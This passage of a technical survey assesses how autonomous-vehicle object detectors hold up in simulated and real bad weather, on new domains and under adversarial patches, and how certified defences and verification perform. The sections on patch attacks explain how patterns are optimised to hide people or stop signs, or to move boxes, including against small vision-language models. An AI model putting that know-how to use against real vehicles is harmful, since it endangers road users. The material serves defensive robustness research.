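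The usual robustness score is the mean performance under corruption (mPC), which Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GramLoop*, calculate as the plain average of AP over all the altered conditions:

mPC = (1/75) Σ AP(c, s),

where c is the corruption and s its severity. Dividing mPC by the AP on unaltered images gives the share of its accuracy that the detector keeps.

KITTI-C and nuScenes-C extend the method to lidar. Together they draw on 27 corruptions of camera images, lidar readings or both, including weather, sensor noise, motion blur, distorted objects and misaligned sensors. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives nuScenes-C results for the camera-only detector BEVFormer and the lidar detector CenterPoint. The figures are mAP in per cent, averaged over the five severities.

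| Simulated condition | BEVFormer (cameras) | CenterPoint (lidar) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7 | 59.3 |
| Snow | 5.7 | 55.9 |
| Rain | 25.0 | 56.1 |
| Fog | 32.8 | 43.8 |
| Strong sunlight | 41.7 | 54.2 |

Simulated snow reduces the camera detector's mAP by 86 per cent and the lidar detector's by 6 per cent. The lidar detector's mAP falls most in fog. Some faults inside the vehicle do more harm than any of this weather. CenterPoint's mAP falls to 20.8 when part of the lidar's field of view is missing, and to 11.0 when the software does not correct properly for the car's own movement.

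An average score across image corruptions depends on which ones the benchmark's designers chose. COCO-C gives image compression the same weight as fog and includes neither rain nor darkness.

The severity levels are also arbitrary. Song and colleagues note that the levels in KITTI-C and nuScenes-C do not correspond to physical units such as snowfall or visibility. *RESBev* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark whose designers "carefully determined" its three levels "to avoid excessive performance drops", so the size of the drop is partly their choice. According to *AegisBench* (2026), an earlier test of drones that search for people in distress added generic fog, snow and ice without calibrating their severity. A developer therefore cannot use a performance drop at "severity 3" to work out the visibility below which a vehicle should not drive in fog.

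### How well artificial weather predicts real weather

Altering images is much easier than waiting for snow, but it is useful only if it leads to the same conclusions as real snow. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* for segmentation models, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes. They took models trained on Cityscapes, a collection of ordinary street scenes, and scored each one on Cityscapes images with the 15 corruptions at severity 3 and on ACDC, a set of street photographs taken in real fog, rain, snow and darkness. They then calculated how closely the two scores correlated across the models.

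| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

The average score is a fair guide to which models cope better with real bad weather, and performance on artificial snow is a good guide to performance on real snow. But performance on artificial fog explains only about 12 per cent of the variation in models' performance in real fog (0.35²), and artificial frost is a better predictor. The brightness corruption is a weak guide to performance at night, as expected, because it makes images brighter.

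A high correlation means that two tests rank the models similarly, but the losses can still differ in size. If every model lost 5 points in artificial snow and 30 in real snow, the correlation would still be perfect. Tests with artificial corruption can therefore help a developer choose between models, but they can't be used to predict how many pedestrians the chosen model will miss in a snowstorm. Detectors may also behave differently from the segmentation models in this study.

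One remedy is to match the artificial weather to real photographs. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for software that counts people in crowds, uses two measures of image appearance for rain and two for snow. At every severity, the altered images must fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of real bad-weather photographs on these measures. This keeps the artificial snow within a realistic range, but the benchmark does not check whether the models that do best in artificial snow also do best in real snow.

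### Real fog, rain, snow and night

A November 2026 study used real weather throughout. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, a large collection of American driving video. Without further training, they tested the detectors on 3,563 other clear images from BDD100K and on 3,134 photographs from ACDC. They measured mAP over four classes (cars, buses, trucks and people) at an IoU of 0.5 and calculated the drop in each condition as

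drop = (clear mAP − mAP in that condition) / clear mAP,

counting any improvement as zero. Their Weather Robustness Index (WRI) is the average mAP over the four ACDC conditions divided by the clear mAP.

| Detector | Clear mAP | Drop in fog | Drop in rain | Drop in snow | Drop at night | WRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.60 | 0% | 29% | 24% | 58% | 0.73 |
| YOLOv8m | 0.67 | 0% | 25% | 23% | 53% | 0.75 |
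| YOLO11m | 0.68 | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% | 0.75 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.56 | 0% | 19% | 16% | 50% | 0.80 |
| DETR | 0.28 | 3% | 35% | 24% | 63% | 0.69 |

Every detector lost at least half its mAP at night, while fog barely reduced mAP. Both results are less clear-cut because mAP gives each class equal weight, however few examples it has. The fog photographs contain only 23 buses. YOLO11m's AP on buses rose from 0.62 in clear weather to 0.69 in fog, which helped offset a 10 per cent fall in its AP on people when the classes were averaged.

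The night photographs contain 57 buses and 22 trucks, which make up less than 3 per cent of the labelled objects but count for half of the score. YOLO11m found five of the 22 trucks, and with so few examples its true recall for trucks could be anywhere from about 10 to 43 per cent. When only cars and people are counted, YOLO11m's score falls by 27 per cent at night instead of 54. That would still be a serious loss, especially since its recall for people fell from 55 per cent in clear daylight to 36 per cent at night.

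The WRI can also mislead because it is a ratio. Faster R-CNN has the highest WRI, yet YOLO11m has a higher mAP in all four conditions. A carmaker choosing by WRI would pick the detector whose mAP falls by a smaller proportion, even though it is less accurate.

The drops combine the effect of the weather with that of new surroundings. The clear images show American roads, whereas ACDC's images show Swiss roads with different traffic and come from different cameras. Mahin and colleagues give no clear-weather score for ACDC, so their results don't separate the two effects.

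AP also combines results across all confidence thresholds, but a vehicle has to use a particular one. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) looked for thresholds at which an unchanged YOLOv8x detector would miss no more than 20 per cent of objects. With a threshold chosen for clear days on BDD100K, the detector missed 28 to 36 per cent at night. Lowering the threshold enough to meet the target at night produced 43 to 117 false detections per image, far too many for a planner to act on.

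Meeting the same target produced far fewer false detections on DAWN, a set of photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and sandstorms, with 1.6 to 6.2 per image. However, each kind of weather needed its own threshold, because a single threshold for all of DAWN missed 25 per cent of objects in fog. Adjusting the threshold seems to be workable in some bad weather but not in darkness, although part of the contrast may come from differences between the two collections. Collections of real bad-weather images are also small. DAWN has 1,027 images and Foggy Driving has 101.

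### Approaching a stop sign

Tests on separate photographs do not show whether a car would recognise an object early enough to stop. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a February 2026 study from NIST, the US standards institute, addresses this with a simulated car approaching a stop sign at 48 km/h. Five detectors trained on COCO (YOLOv8, YOLOv9, RT-DETR and two versions of DETR) each give a confidence score for the sign. Their average must reach 0.75 before the car comes within its stopping distance, and must stay there. The study calculates that distance in metres as

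d = s·r/3.6 + s²/(250·f),

where s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction of the road. With a reaction time of one second, the car needs about 26 metres on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and 51 metres on wet asphalt (f = 0.25).

The main experiment varied cloud, rain, fog, and the sun's height and direction, with three settings for each of these five factors. Combining these with four degrees of obstruction gave 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios. Another 1,056 scenarios used more extreme weather and more kinds of obstruction.

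Among the weather settings, fog and a low sun had the greatest effect. YOLOv8's confidence fell as the fog thickened, at every level of obstruction. The lowest sun setting in the main experiment was 10 degrees below the horizon, so the "low sun" result mostly reflects darkness rather than glare. In two scenarios with an altered stop sign, average confidence at the stopping distance was about 0.40 in clear daylight but 0.02 in dense fog with the sun 10 degrees above the horizon, which suggests that fog and a low sun can have a strong combined effect.

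Partly hiding the sign was at least as harmful. In clear daylight with a parked ambulance in the way, the average confidence was practically zero at the stopping distance and passed 0.75 only at about 13.5 metres. Adding cloud, rain, fog and darkness delayed recognition by only another metre or two. In a rainy night scenario with the same ambulance, the confidence rose to 0.68, fell to 0.55 as the car came closer, and passed 0.75 at 12.5 metres. A planner that had begun to brake might have released the brakes during the dip. These are selected cases, and the study does not calculate a failure rate from its scenarios.

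The simulated results probably understate the danger of rain. The study used the dry-road stopping distance in every simulation, including those with heavy rain. On a wet road the car would have to recognise the sign from about twice as far away.

The researchers also drove a real car towards a stop sign with a person standing partly in front of it. At 10 mph (16 km/h), the average confidence passed 0.75 at about 28 metres, but dropped from 0.85 to 0.15 at 10 metres. It recovered at 7 metres, just before the stopping distance of 6 metres. At 25 mph (40 km/h), the average confidence stayed near zero until the car was inside its stopping distance of 19 metres, and passed 0.75 only at 13 metres. All five detectors missed the sign during that approach, so disagreement between them, a common signal of uncertainty, would have given no warning.

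These runs confirm that late and unstable recognition also occurs outside the simulator. Two reported runs are too few to separate the effect of speed from other differences, such as how much of the sign the person covered. The simulator has simplified weather and no motion blur, so it may make fast approaches look easier than they are.

### New places, styles and objects

A detector can also fail in clear weather because a place looks different from the images the detector was trained on. A tester could measure this effect by comparing clear-weather scores from the old and new cities, then measure any further loss in the new city's rain or darkness. If mAP were 0.68 in the old city, 0.60 in the new city on a clear day and 0.45 there in rain, the move would account for 0.08 of the loss and the rain for 0.15. The comparison between BDD100K and ACDC gives only the combined loss from the change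 in place and conditions.

COCO-O tests a larger change in appearance. It contains 6,782 images of familiar COCO objects in six visual domains, including sketches, paintings and handmade versions. Its main measure is

effective robustness = AP on COCO-O − 0.45 × AP on COCO,

which assumes that a typical detector keeps 45 per cent of its AP. A detector with an AP of 50 on COCO should therefore score 22.5 on COCO-O, and if it scores 30, its effective robustness is 7.5. The test is a good way to find out whether a detector depends on photographic texture, but a robot or car will meet few painted objects outside posters and advertisements.

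Image generators can produce changes closer to those a machine might encounter. *SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) starts with a written requirement and images on which the vision model being tested satisfies it. A generator changes one feature that should make no difference, such as the colour of the vehicle ahead. Another model then looks for common features among the images that now cause failures, to guide the next round of changes.

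One requirement was that a car must not accelerate when a vehicle is less than 10 metres ahead in its lane. Changing that vehicle's colour to blue, green or teal repeatedly caused failures, as did changing it into a truck. A generated dust storm, which had no equivalent in the available data, caused failures in a Mars rover model that had to identify large rocks. The method is useful for finding weaknesses before a machine encounters the conditions that expose them. It depends on the generator changing nothing else, so testers still need to check that the altered vehicle is the same size and at the same distance.

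It is harder to test how a detector handles objects that were absent from its training. A conventional detector can only report the classes on its list, so it will either ignore a sofa lying on a motorway or give it the wrong name. Ordinary scoring often leaves out these errors, because the people who labelled the test images used a similar list. If nobody labelled the sofa, missing it does not lower the detector's score, and a correct box around it counts as a false detection.

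Open-vocabulary detectors are meant to remove the fixed list of classes by matching regions of an image to words, so a user can ask for "sofa" without training the detector on sofas. To test them, researchers leave some classes out of training and check whether the detector can find them by name. *Towards Domain-Generalized Open-Vocabulary Object Detection* (2026) combines this test with image changes such as frost, and warns that the match between image and words, on which the method depends, can itself fail when the image looks different. In *Evaluating the Performance of Open-Vocabulary Object Detection in Low-quality Image* (2025), all six detectors lost significant accuracy when the COCO images were severely degraded. These detectors also find only the objects someone thinks to name, which is a serious limitation for a car that may meet anything. An occupancy grid can represent an obstacle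 without naming it, provided that the sensors register the obstacle.

### Large pretrained and vision-language models

Training on far more images reduces some of these losses. DINOv3 is a general-purpose vision network with 7 billion parameters, trained on 1.7 billion unlabelled images. Chen and colleagues tested it with a detector attached, and the effective robustness formula implies that this combination has an AP of about 65.6 on ordinary COCO images.

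| Test | AP | Share of ordinary AP |
|---|---|---|
| COCO-O (six visual domains) | 66.3 | 101% |
| COCO-P (17 perturbations) | 59.1 | 90% |
| COCO-C (15 corruptions) | 54.9 | 84% |

This detector lost no AP when the image style changed, although by the formula a typical detector would lose more than half. Its training collection was so large that sketches and paintings were perhaps no longer unfamiliar. Corrupted images still clearly lowered its average score, and the effect varied widely with the type of corruption. In a segmentation test with the same network, artificial fog lowered the score only from 62.6 to 61.4, but motion blur lowered it to 55.7 and frost to 53.7.

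This robust network is also slow. It took 2.7 seconds per image on a data-centre processor, and a car at 50 km/h would travel 38 metres in that time. Chen and colleagues added a further processing step that raised the COCO-C score by less than 0.1 points and nearly doubled the running time. Vehicle makers would need a much smaller model and would have to test it separately.

Large-scale pretraining alone does not always make a detector robust to bad weather. Song and colleagues built a detector on SAM, a vision model trained on 11 million images. On KITTI-C, its average precision for cars fell from 87.0 on unaltered images to 56.8 in simulated rain. Further pretraining on driving images raised the rain score to 86.8, but those images contained the same types of corruption as the test. The improvement is real for conditions that developers can foresee and simulate, but it is poor evidence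 of how the detector would perform in others.

Vision-language models, which combine images with text, show a more modest advantage. *RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) used simulated darkness, excess brightness, fog, snow, rain and motion blur to test vision-language models that write out a driving path. These models were more robust than driving models without language in most conditions, but the researchers still judged their robustness inadequate.

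Such models sometimes produce no usable path at all, and earlier tests simply left those cases out. The study therefore scores collisions as

(collision rate with corruption / collision rate without) × (1 + share of invalid answers).

If the collision rate doubles and a tenth of the answers are invalid, the score is 2.2. This penalty is mild, because a car with no path to follow a tenth of the time could not drive safely.

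### How often each condition occurs

None of these results can be converted into an accident rate without knowing how often a vehicle meets each condition. The overall share of pedestrians missed is

Σ w(c) × m(c),

where w(c) is the share of pedestrians that the vehicle meets in condition c and m(c) is the miss rate in that condition. In the cross-weather study, YOLO11m missed 45 per cent of labelled people in clear daylight and 64 per cent at night, counting people at all distances. A delivery van that meets 90 per cent of its pedestrians in clear daylight and the rest at night would miss 47 per cent of them with this detector. A taxi that meets 80 per cent of them at night would miss 60 per cent. The plain average over fog, rain, snow and night is 57 per cent, which is wrong for both vehicles.

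Weather records give the hours of rain but not how many people cross the road in that time. Pedestrians may be fewer in a downpour but harder to see. Combinations of conditions also matter, as the stop-sign scenarios showed, and each added factor multiplies the number of cases to test and to estimate. The standard test suites also omit some conditions. COCO-C, for example, has no corruption for sun glare or airborne dust, both of which feature in NHTSA's investigation of Tesla crashes in poor visibility.

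Rare conditions can account for much of a vehicle's risk. If dense fog makes up one thousandth of a vehicle's driving but makes a dangerous miss a thousand times as likely, the vehicle will have about as many dangerous misses in dense fog as in all its other driving. Estimating that risk requires many images of dense fog, but the public collections of real fog images are among the smallest for any condition.

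## Tests with deliberately altered objects

The most studied kind of adversarial attack uses an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that an attacker can stick on a road sign or wear on a shirt. A hiding attack makes the detector miss a real object, and an appearing attack makes it report one that isn't there. Researchers report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the patch had the intended effect. A trial can be a single image or a complete drive past a sign, and the same patch can have very different success rates depending on which is used.

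### Why a printed pattern can fool a detector

Training leads a detector to rely on whatever combinations of pixels best separated objects from background in its training images, and these may not be the features people look for. In a simplified example, suppose a detector adds up the evidence for "person" and reports one if the total reaches 4. The head contributes 3 and the legs 2. A plain grey square on the chest contributes nothing, so the total is 5 and the detector still finds the person. If the square instead has a pattern that contributes −4, the total falls to 1 and the detector reports nobody, although the head and legs are in full view.

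Researchers find such a pattern using the same mathematics that trains a network, but they adjust the picture instead of the network. Over many images, a program calculates how each pixel of the patch affects the detector's score and changes the pixels to lower that score. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, also varied the patch's angle and brightness during this process so that its effect would not depend on one exact view. Their patches for conventional detectors had fine, busy textures, while those for vision-language models contained shapes resembling text.

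In a white-box attack, the attacker has the complete model and can calculate directly how an alteration affects its output. Carmakers keep their models secret, so an outsider would normally have to use a transfer attack, which means designing the patch on a public model and hoping that it also works on the car's. An adaptive attack also takes account of the target's defences.

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, photographed 30 printed patches at distances of up to nine metres. The detector's AP for people rose from 60 per cent at close range to 85 per cent at nine metres, so the patches lost much of their effect with distance. They were also less effective in brighter light. A car at 48 km/h needs about 26 metres to stop on a dry road, so it has to detect a person from much farther away than the nine metres tested.

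In the best-known early demonstration, in 2018, Eykholt and colleagues used stickers to hide stop signs from an academic detector. They reported a success rate of 63.5 per cent on the detector they had designed the stickers for, but 18.9 per cent on others. The study did not test a commercial vehicle, although news reports at the time warned that stickers could confuse self-driving cars.

### Four commercial cars

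Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether the published attacks work on commercial cars. They borrowed or rented four recent models from best-selling US brands and recreated three hiding attacks: the 2018 stickers (RP2), SIB from 2019 and FTE from 2022. They designed each attack using two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN.

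One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs and one recognised both, giving five pairings of car and sign. With three attacks and two public detectors, there were 30 combinations. Wang and colleagues drove past each altered sign three times at 5 mph (8 km/h) on the roof of a car park in afternoon sun. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

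| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations tested on cars | Combinations that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 10 | 1 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 10 | 1 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 10 | 0 |
| Overall | 51.6% (average) | 30 | 2 (6.67%) |

The attack had no effect in any of the three runs in 28 combinations and worked in all three in the other two. Both successes involved stop signs and the same car, which still recognised every altered speed limit sign. The original results also did not reliably predict which attack would work. RP2, the weakest in its own paper, hid the stop sign from this car in all three runs, while FTE, whose inventors had reported fooling an unnamed commercial vehicle, failed on all four cars.

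The figures of 6.67 and 51.6 per cent don't measure quite the same thing. The original papers' results mostly come from single images tested on academic models, whereas Wang and colleagues counted complete drives past a sign. Three runs are also few, since an attack that works half the time would fail all three in one case out of eight. More runs would have taken many hours per car, during which the light would have changed. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 per cent of cars with sign recognition sold in the US in 2023. They counted all sales of five brands, although they tested one model from each of only four, and assumed that a brand uses similar software throughout its range.

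### Signs that stay in memory

Wang and colleagues investigated why the attacks worked so much less well on cars. They showed each stationary car a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still displayed the sign. An ordinary tracker keeps an object it can no longer detect for about three seconds at most, but these cars stored the sign and its location until they had passed it.

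This design makes hiding a sign much harder, because the car stores a sign after a single successful detection on the way. Suppose a car has n chances to recognise a sign, and the attack works at each one independently with probability p. The attack hides a real sign only if it works every time, which has probability pⁿ, but it creates a false sign if it works at least once, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With n = 20, the results are as follows.

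| Success at each moment (p) | Real sign stays hidden | False sign appears |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | practically 0% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 0.0001% | 99.9999% |
| 0.9 | 12% | practically 100% |
| 0.99 | 82% | practically 100% |

An attack that works on half of all images would almost never hide a sign from such a car. It would have to work at about 97 per cent of moments to hide a sign in half of all approaches. A false sign needs a success rate of only 5 per cent at each moment to appear in most approaches.

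As with ordinary missed detections, the patch's successes are unlikely to be independent, because the same patch is present in every image. If it either works throughout an approach or fails throughout, both probabilities equal p. The true probabilities should lie between p and the values for independent successes.

The metric that Wang and colleagues propose allows the success rate to vary with distance. They divide the approach into k equal stretches and measure the share of images in each in which the hiding attack works (fᵢ) or the appearing attack works (gᵢ). The success rates for a whole approach are then

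SysHA = Π fᵢ^(m/k) for hiding and SysAA = 1 − Π (1 − gᵢ)^(m/k) for appearing,

where m = d/(v·t) is the number of chances to store the sign. Here d is the distance from which the car would normally detect it, v is the car's speed and t is the time the car needs to store it.

A hiding attack can fail if it is weak over a single stretch of the approach, because the car may detect the sign there for long enough to store it. In a white-box test over 30 metres, RP2 hid the sign in nearly every image beyond 20 metres but in only 10 per cent of those between 5 and 10 metres. Its average success rate was 56.8 per cent before storage was taken into account. At 25 mph (40 km/h), its SysHA is about 10 per cent if the car needs one second to store a sign (m = 2.7) and about 1 per cent if it needs half a second. Wang and colleagues averaged RP2's SysHA over three speeds and a range of storage times and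 obtained 6.6 per cent. On the same basis, the success rate fell from 87.1 to 45.1 per cent for SIB and from 47.5 to 5.2 per cent for FTE.

The effect is reversed for appearing attacks. The hiding attack looks stronger when the two designs by SIB's creators are compared image by image. Over a whole approach, however, the appearing attack succeeds 87.6 per cent of the time with full knowledge of the model and 64.2 per cent when transferred to other models, compared with 45.1 and 12.4 per cent for the hiding attack. Wang and colleagues did not try appearing attacks on the four cars, so the low overall success rate is no evidence that the cars would resist false signs, which could make a car brake for no reason or show the wrong speed limit.

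The formula also suggests that the car-park tests were unfavourable to the attacks. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, compared with 4.5 seconds at 25 mph, so it has about five times as many chances to store the sign. Some attacks that failed at 5 mph might therefore work at road speed. Memory cannot fully explain why attacks failed, however, because two attacks fooled a car that stored signs, and the only car that did not store them recognised the stop sign in every test.

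### Missing boxes and misplaced boxes

A success rate also omits what the detector reports instead of the object. Liang and colleagues compared six object detectors with five vision-language models small enough to run on board a robot or vehicle. They designed a separate patch for each model and pasted it digitally onto the chest of a person in each test image. They counted only images in which the model still found the person when a plain grey square of the same size took the patch's place, to exclude failures caused by covering part of the body.

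They sorted the failures into three types. In an omission, the model gives no box. In a substitution, it puts the box on the patch. In a displacement, it puts the box somewhere that matches neither the person nor the patch. The table gives the share of images with each type of failure for four of the models. "Everyday" images come from the same collections as those used to design the patches. "Street" images come from the Waymo Open Dataset, recorded from cars.

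| Model and images | All failures | Omission | Substitution | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s, everyday | 78.3% | 72.8% | 0% | 5.5% |
| YOLO11s, street | 86.1% | 81.5% | 0% | 4.6% |
| GDINO-Base, everyday | 54.9% | 29.9% | 10.7% | 14.3% |
| GDINO-Base, street | 40.2% | 1.4% | 18.0% | 20.9% |
| InternVL3-2B, everyday | 57.7% | 56.7% | 0% | 1.0% |
| InternVL3-2B, street | 35.4% | 4.6% | 1.3% | 29.5% |
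| Qwen3-VL-2B, everyday | 20.1% | 0% | 1.5% | 18.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, street | 39.7% | 0% | 0.9% | 38.8% |

YOLO11s is a conventional detector, GDINO-Base is an open-vocabulary detector, and the last two are vision-language models. Neither the detectors nor the vision-language models were clearly safer. On everyday images, total failures ranged from 18.2 to 78.3 per cent for the six detectors and from 9.2 to 57.7 per cent for the five vision-language models.

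The type of failure depended largely on how a model outputs boxes. A patch can remove a conventional detector's box by pushing its score below the confidence threshold. InternVL3-2B begins each box with a special marker, so a patch that suppresses the marker also removes the box. Qwen3-VL-2B writes coordinates as ordinary text and produces a box whatever it is shown, so the patch can only move the box. The lower failure rates of such models may partly reflect an attack poorly suited to them, and one aimed at the coordinates might do more damage.

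Substitution and displacement are harder for the rest of the machine to notice than a missed detection, because the planner still receives a well-formed box, often without a confidence score that might reveal a problem. A robot that receives no location for a person can stop and look again, but a box in the wrong place gives it no obvious reason to do so. A box on the patch can also distort distance estimates. If a person fills a box 100 pixels high and the patch is 20 pixels high, software that judges distance by apparent height would place the person five times too far away.

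Liang and colleagues describe omissions as visible to the downstream system, but this is not always true on the road. A detector that misses a person can return the same empty result that it would correctly return for an empty street. The car can recognise the omission only if something else, such as its tracker or another sensor, indicates that a person should be there.

InternVL3-2B failed less often on street images, but most of its failures there were displacements rather than omissions. This comparison uses only 305 of the 999 street images, because the model could not find the people in the others even behind a grey square. Small changes in the prompt's wording also affected the results. The patch for another model, MiniCPM-V 4.6, succeeded in 9.2 per cent of images with the prompt used to design it and in 42.7 per cent with a paraphrase. All these figures come from white-box attacks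 on digital images, so they show what a well-informed attacker might achieve rather than what a printed shirt would do in the street.

An attack on a camera alone may fail in a vehicle that also has lidar, because a printed pattern changes an object's colour but not its shape. This protection depends on how the software resolves disagreements between the two sensors. Zhuo and colleagues note that adding sensors helps only to the extent that those sensors are reliable, and other researchers have shown that attackers can feed false signals to a lidar. If a camera attack worked 50 per cent of the time and an independent lidar attack worked 5 per cent of the time, both would work together 2.5 per cent of the time. A single object designed to fool both sensors could succeed more often, up to the 5 per cent rate of the weaker attack. Abdelfattah and colleagues studied such joint attacks on car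 detectors in 2021, but there is no test of them on commercial vehicles comparable to the traffic-sign study.

### Defences with and without a guarantee

Most defences look for the patch and remove it before the detector runs. Zheng and colleagues tested nine of these "empirical" defences against patches designed for 11 detectors. Without a defence, the average AP for people was 30.7 per cent. The best defence, NutNet, raised it to 76.5 per cent. PAD reached 76.1 per cent but took about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for a moving vehicle.

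These scores depend heavily on which patches the testers choose, so a good result against known patches is weak evidence that a defence will work against new ones. One defence, SAC, left AP at 4.2 per cent against AdvCloak patches. After retraining on a wider range of patches that still excluded AdvCloak, it reached 71.3 per cent. Adaptive attacks also defeated several defences, including SAC. Natural-looking patches did less harm when no defence was used, but most defences barely reduced that harm.

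A certified defence comes with a proof that holds for every possible pattern within stated limits. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) presents one against hiding attacks. The defence divides the image along evenly spaced vertical and horizontal lines. For each line, it blacks out one side, runs an ordinary detector on the other, and then swaps the sides. If the image contains one patch of reasonable size, some of these partial images will exclude it completely, so the attacker cannot influence what the detector finds in them.

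The software then merges the boxes from all these runs. It discards a box from a partial image if a box from the full image covers more than a set share τ of it. Since the attacker may control the box from the full image, the proof has to allow for the worst case. It guarantees that the final output includes a box with the correct class that covers more than a share T of the object, provided that

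(τ·|b| − |b outside the object|) / |object| > T,

where |b| is the area of the box from the partial image. Suppose a pedestrian fills 4,000 pixels and the detector finds 3,000 of them in a partial image, with no part of the box outside the pedestrian. With τ = 0.6, the left-hand side is 0.6 × 3,000 / 4,000 = 0.45. A tester who requires T = 0.4 can certify the pedestrian if a suitable box exists for every permitted position of the patch.

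The guarantee applies only to objects that pass the test, and it covers only one patch of a stated size, for example 1 per cent of the image, a square of 144 by 144 pixels in a full high-definition picture. It does not ensure an accurate box or prevent false detections. An earlier certified defence, DetectorGuard, could certify only about 10 per cent of the objects in COCO, even with a small patch placed far from them. ObjectSeeker improved on DetectorGuard two- to sixfold. Xiang and colleagues point out that nobody can certify a defence against an attack of unlimited size.

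ObjectSeeker reduces the detector's accuracy on clean images by only about 1 per cent, but it needs far more computing. With 30 lines in each direction, it runs the detector on 120 partial images as well as the original, and the number of runs rises exponentially with the number of patches. It also scored lower than the best empirical defences in Zheng and colleagues' comparison. Against one patch from a known attack, AP with the detector YOLOv3 was 69.2 per cent for ObjectSeeker and 87.4 per cent for NutNet. A developer has to choose between NutNet's better results against known attacks and ObjectSeeker's proof, which also covers unknown ones.

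*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents another approach, HiCert, which guarantees a warning instead of a correct answer for every harmful patched version of a certified image. Earlier methods could not certify an image if the model mislabelled it or gave different labels to masked copies of it, but HiCert can certify many such images. The machine still needs a safe response to the warning, since a car cannot brake hard every time.

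### Proofs about the network itself

Neural-network verification tries to prove a property of the network without adding a defence. The usual property concerns one image x and a limit ε:

for every image x′ in which no pixel value differs from x by more than ε, the network gives the same label.

There are far too many such images to test one by one, so a verifier instead calculates the range of values that each part of the network can produce. If a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and b is between 0.1 and 0.3, then 2a − b must be between 0.5 and 1.1. The verifier carries such ranges through the network. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is still above the highest possible score for any other label, the verifier has proved the property. If the ranges overlap, it divides the problem into smaller cases and tries again.

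*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for networks trained to be easy to verify. The limits are in steps of brightness, with 255 steps from black to full intensity. "Certified accuracy" is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which the verifier completed a proof.

| Images | Largest change per pixel | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
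|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 steps | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 steps | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 step | 41.2% | 27.8% |

CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes, and networks trained without verification in mind label more than 95 per cent of them correctly. Protecting a network against a change of 8 steps, about 3 per cent of the brightness range, therefore lowers its accuracy on unaltered images by nearly 40 percentage points. Even then, the verifier can guarantee the label for only about a third of the images. For a wider network with a limit of 2 steps, the verifier also reached its time limit of 1,000 seconds on 14 per cent of the images.

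The competition includes scaled-down tasks that are closer to driving and robotics. One uses networks that recognise German traffic signs in images 30 to 64 pixels square. Another uses a cut-down YOLO detector on images of 52 by 52 pixels, whereas a high-definition camera image has more than 700 times as many pixels. The property to be checked is that at least one sufficiently confident box still identifies the same object. In a third task, an indoor robot's camera moves slightly, by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre.

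Verification has made progress on problems of this size. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track by proof or counterexample. The tools have bugs, however, and eight of the 13 returned at least one result that the organisers counted as incorrect.

A proof of this kind allows only a tiny change to every pixel, so it does not cover a sticker, which can change a few pixels by any amount. It also applies to only one image, so a proof for one photograph of a stop sign does not guarantee the result for the next image the camera takes.

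### From a success rate to a risk

The expected rate of harm from attacks is

altered objects met per kilometre × attack success rate × share of successes that cause harm.

The studies above measure only the second term, the attack success rate. If one stop sign in a million carried an attack pattern and the success rate were 6.67 per cent, a car would miss about one sign in 15 million because of attacks. If one in a thousand did, it would miss about one in 15,000. None of these studies provides data on how common such signs are. The traffic-sign study also omits the third term, since it recorded what the car displayed but not whether the car or its driver would have stopped.

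The average success rate is a doubtful choice for the second term. It weights all 30 combinations equally, as if attackers picked a car and a pattern at random, but an attacker who had tested the patterns would use one that works. The relevant result for owners of the vulnerable car is three successes out of three, and for owners of the other cars it is none. Every car of a model runs the same software, so one working pattern could affect all of them until the manufacturer changes the software. Wang and colleagues informed all four manufacturers of their results.

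Unlike fog, attacks can also become more or less frequent depending on how often they succeed. A reliable pattern that anyone could print might attract imitators, and a fix might end its use. However, someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can already remove it or cover it with a bag, which works on human drivers too. A patch adds to that danger mainly because people can still read the sign, so nobody may notice that anything is wrong.

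Developers can still use the results without knowing how often attacks occur. They can compare designs under the same attack, or calculate how rare attacks must be to meet a target. If a developer accepts one sign hidden by an attack in every 100 million signs, and attacks always succeed, then no more than one sign in 100 million can carry an attack pattern. If only 6.67 per cent of attacks succeed, the limit is about one sign in 6.7 million. The developer would then need evidence from outside the laboratory that attacks are that rare.

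## Whether a recogniser can tell when it is likely to be wrong

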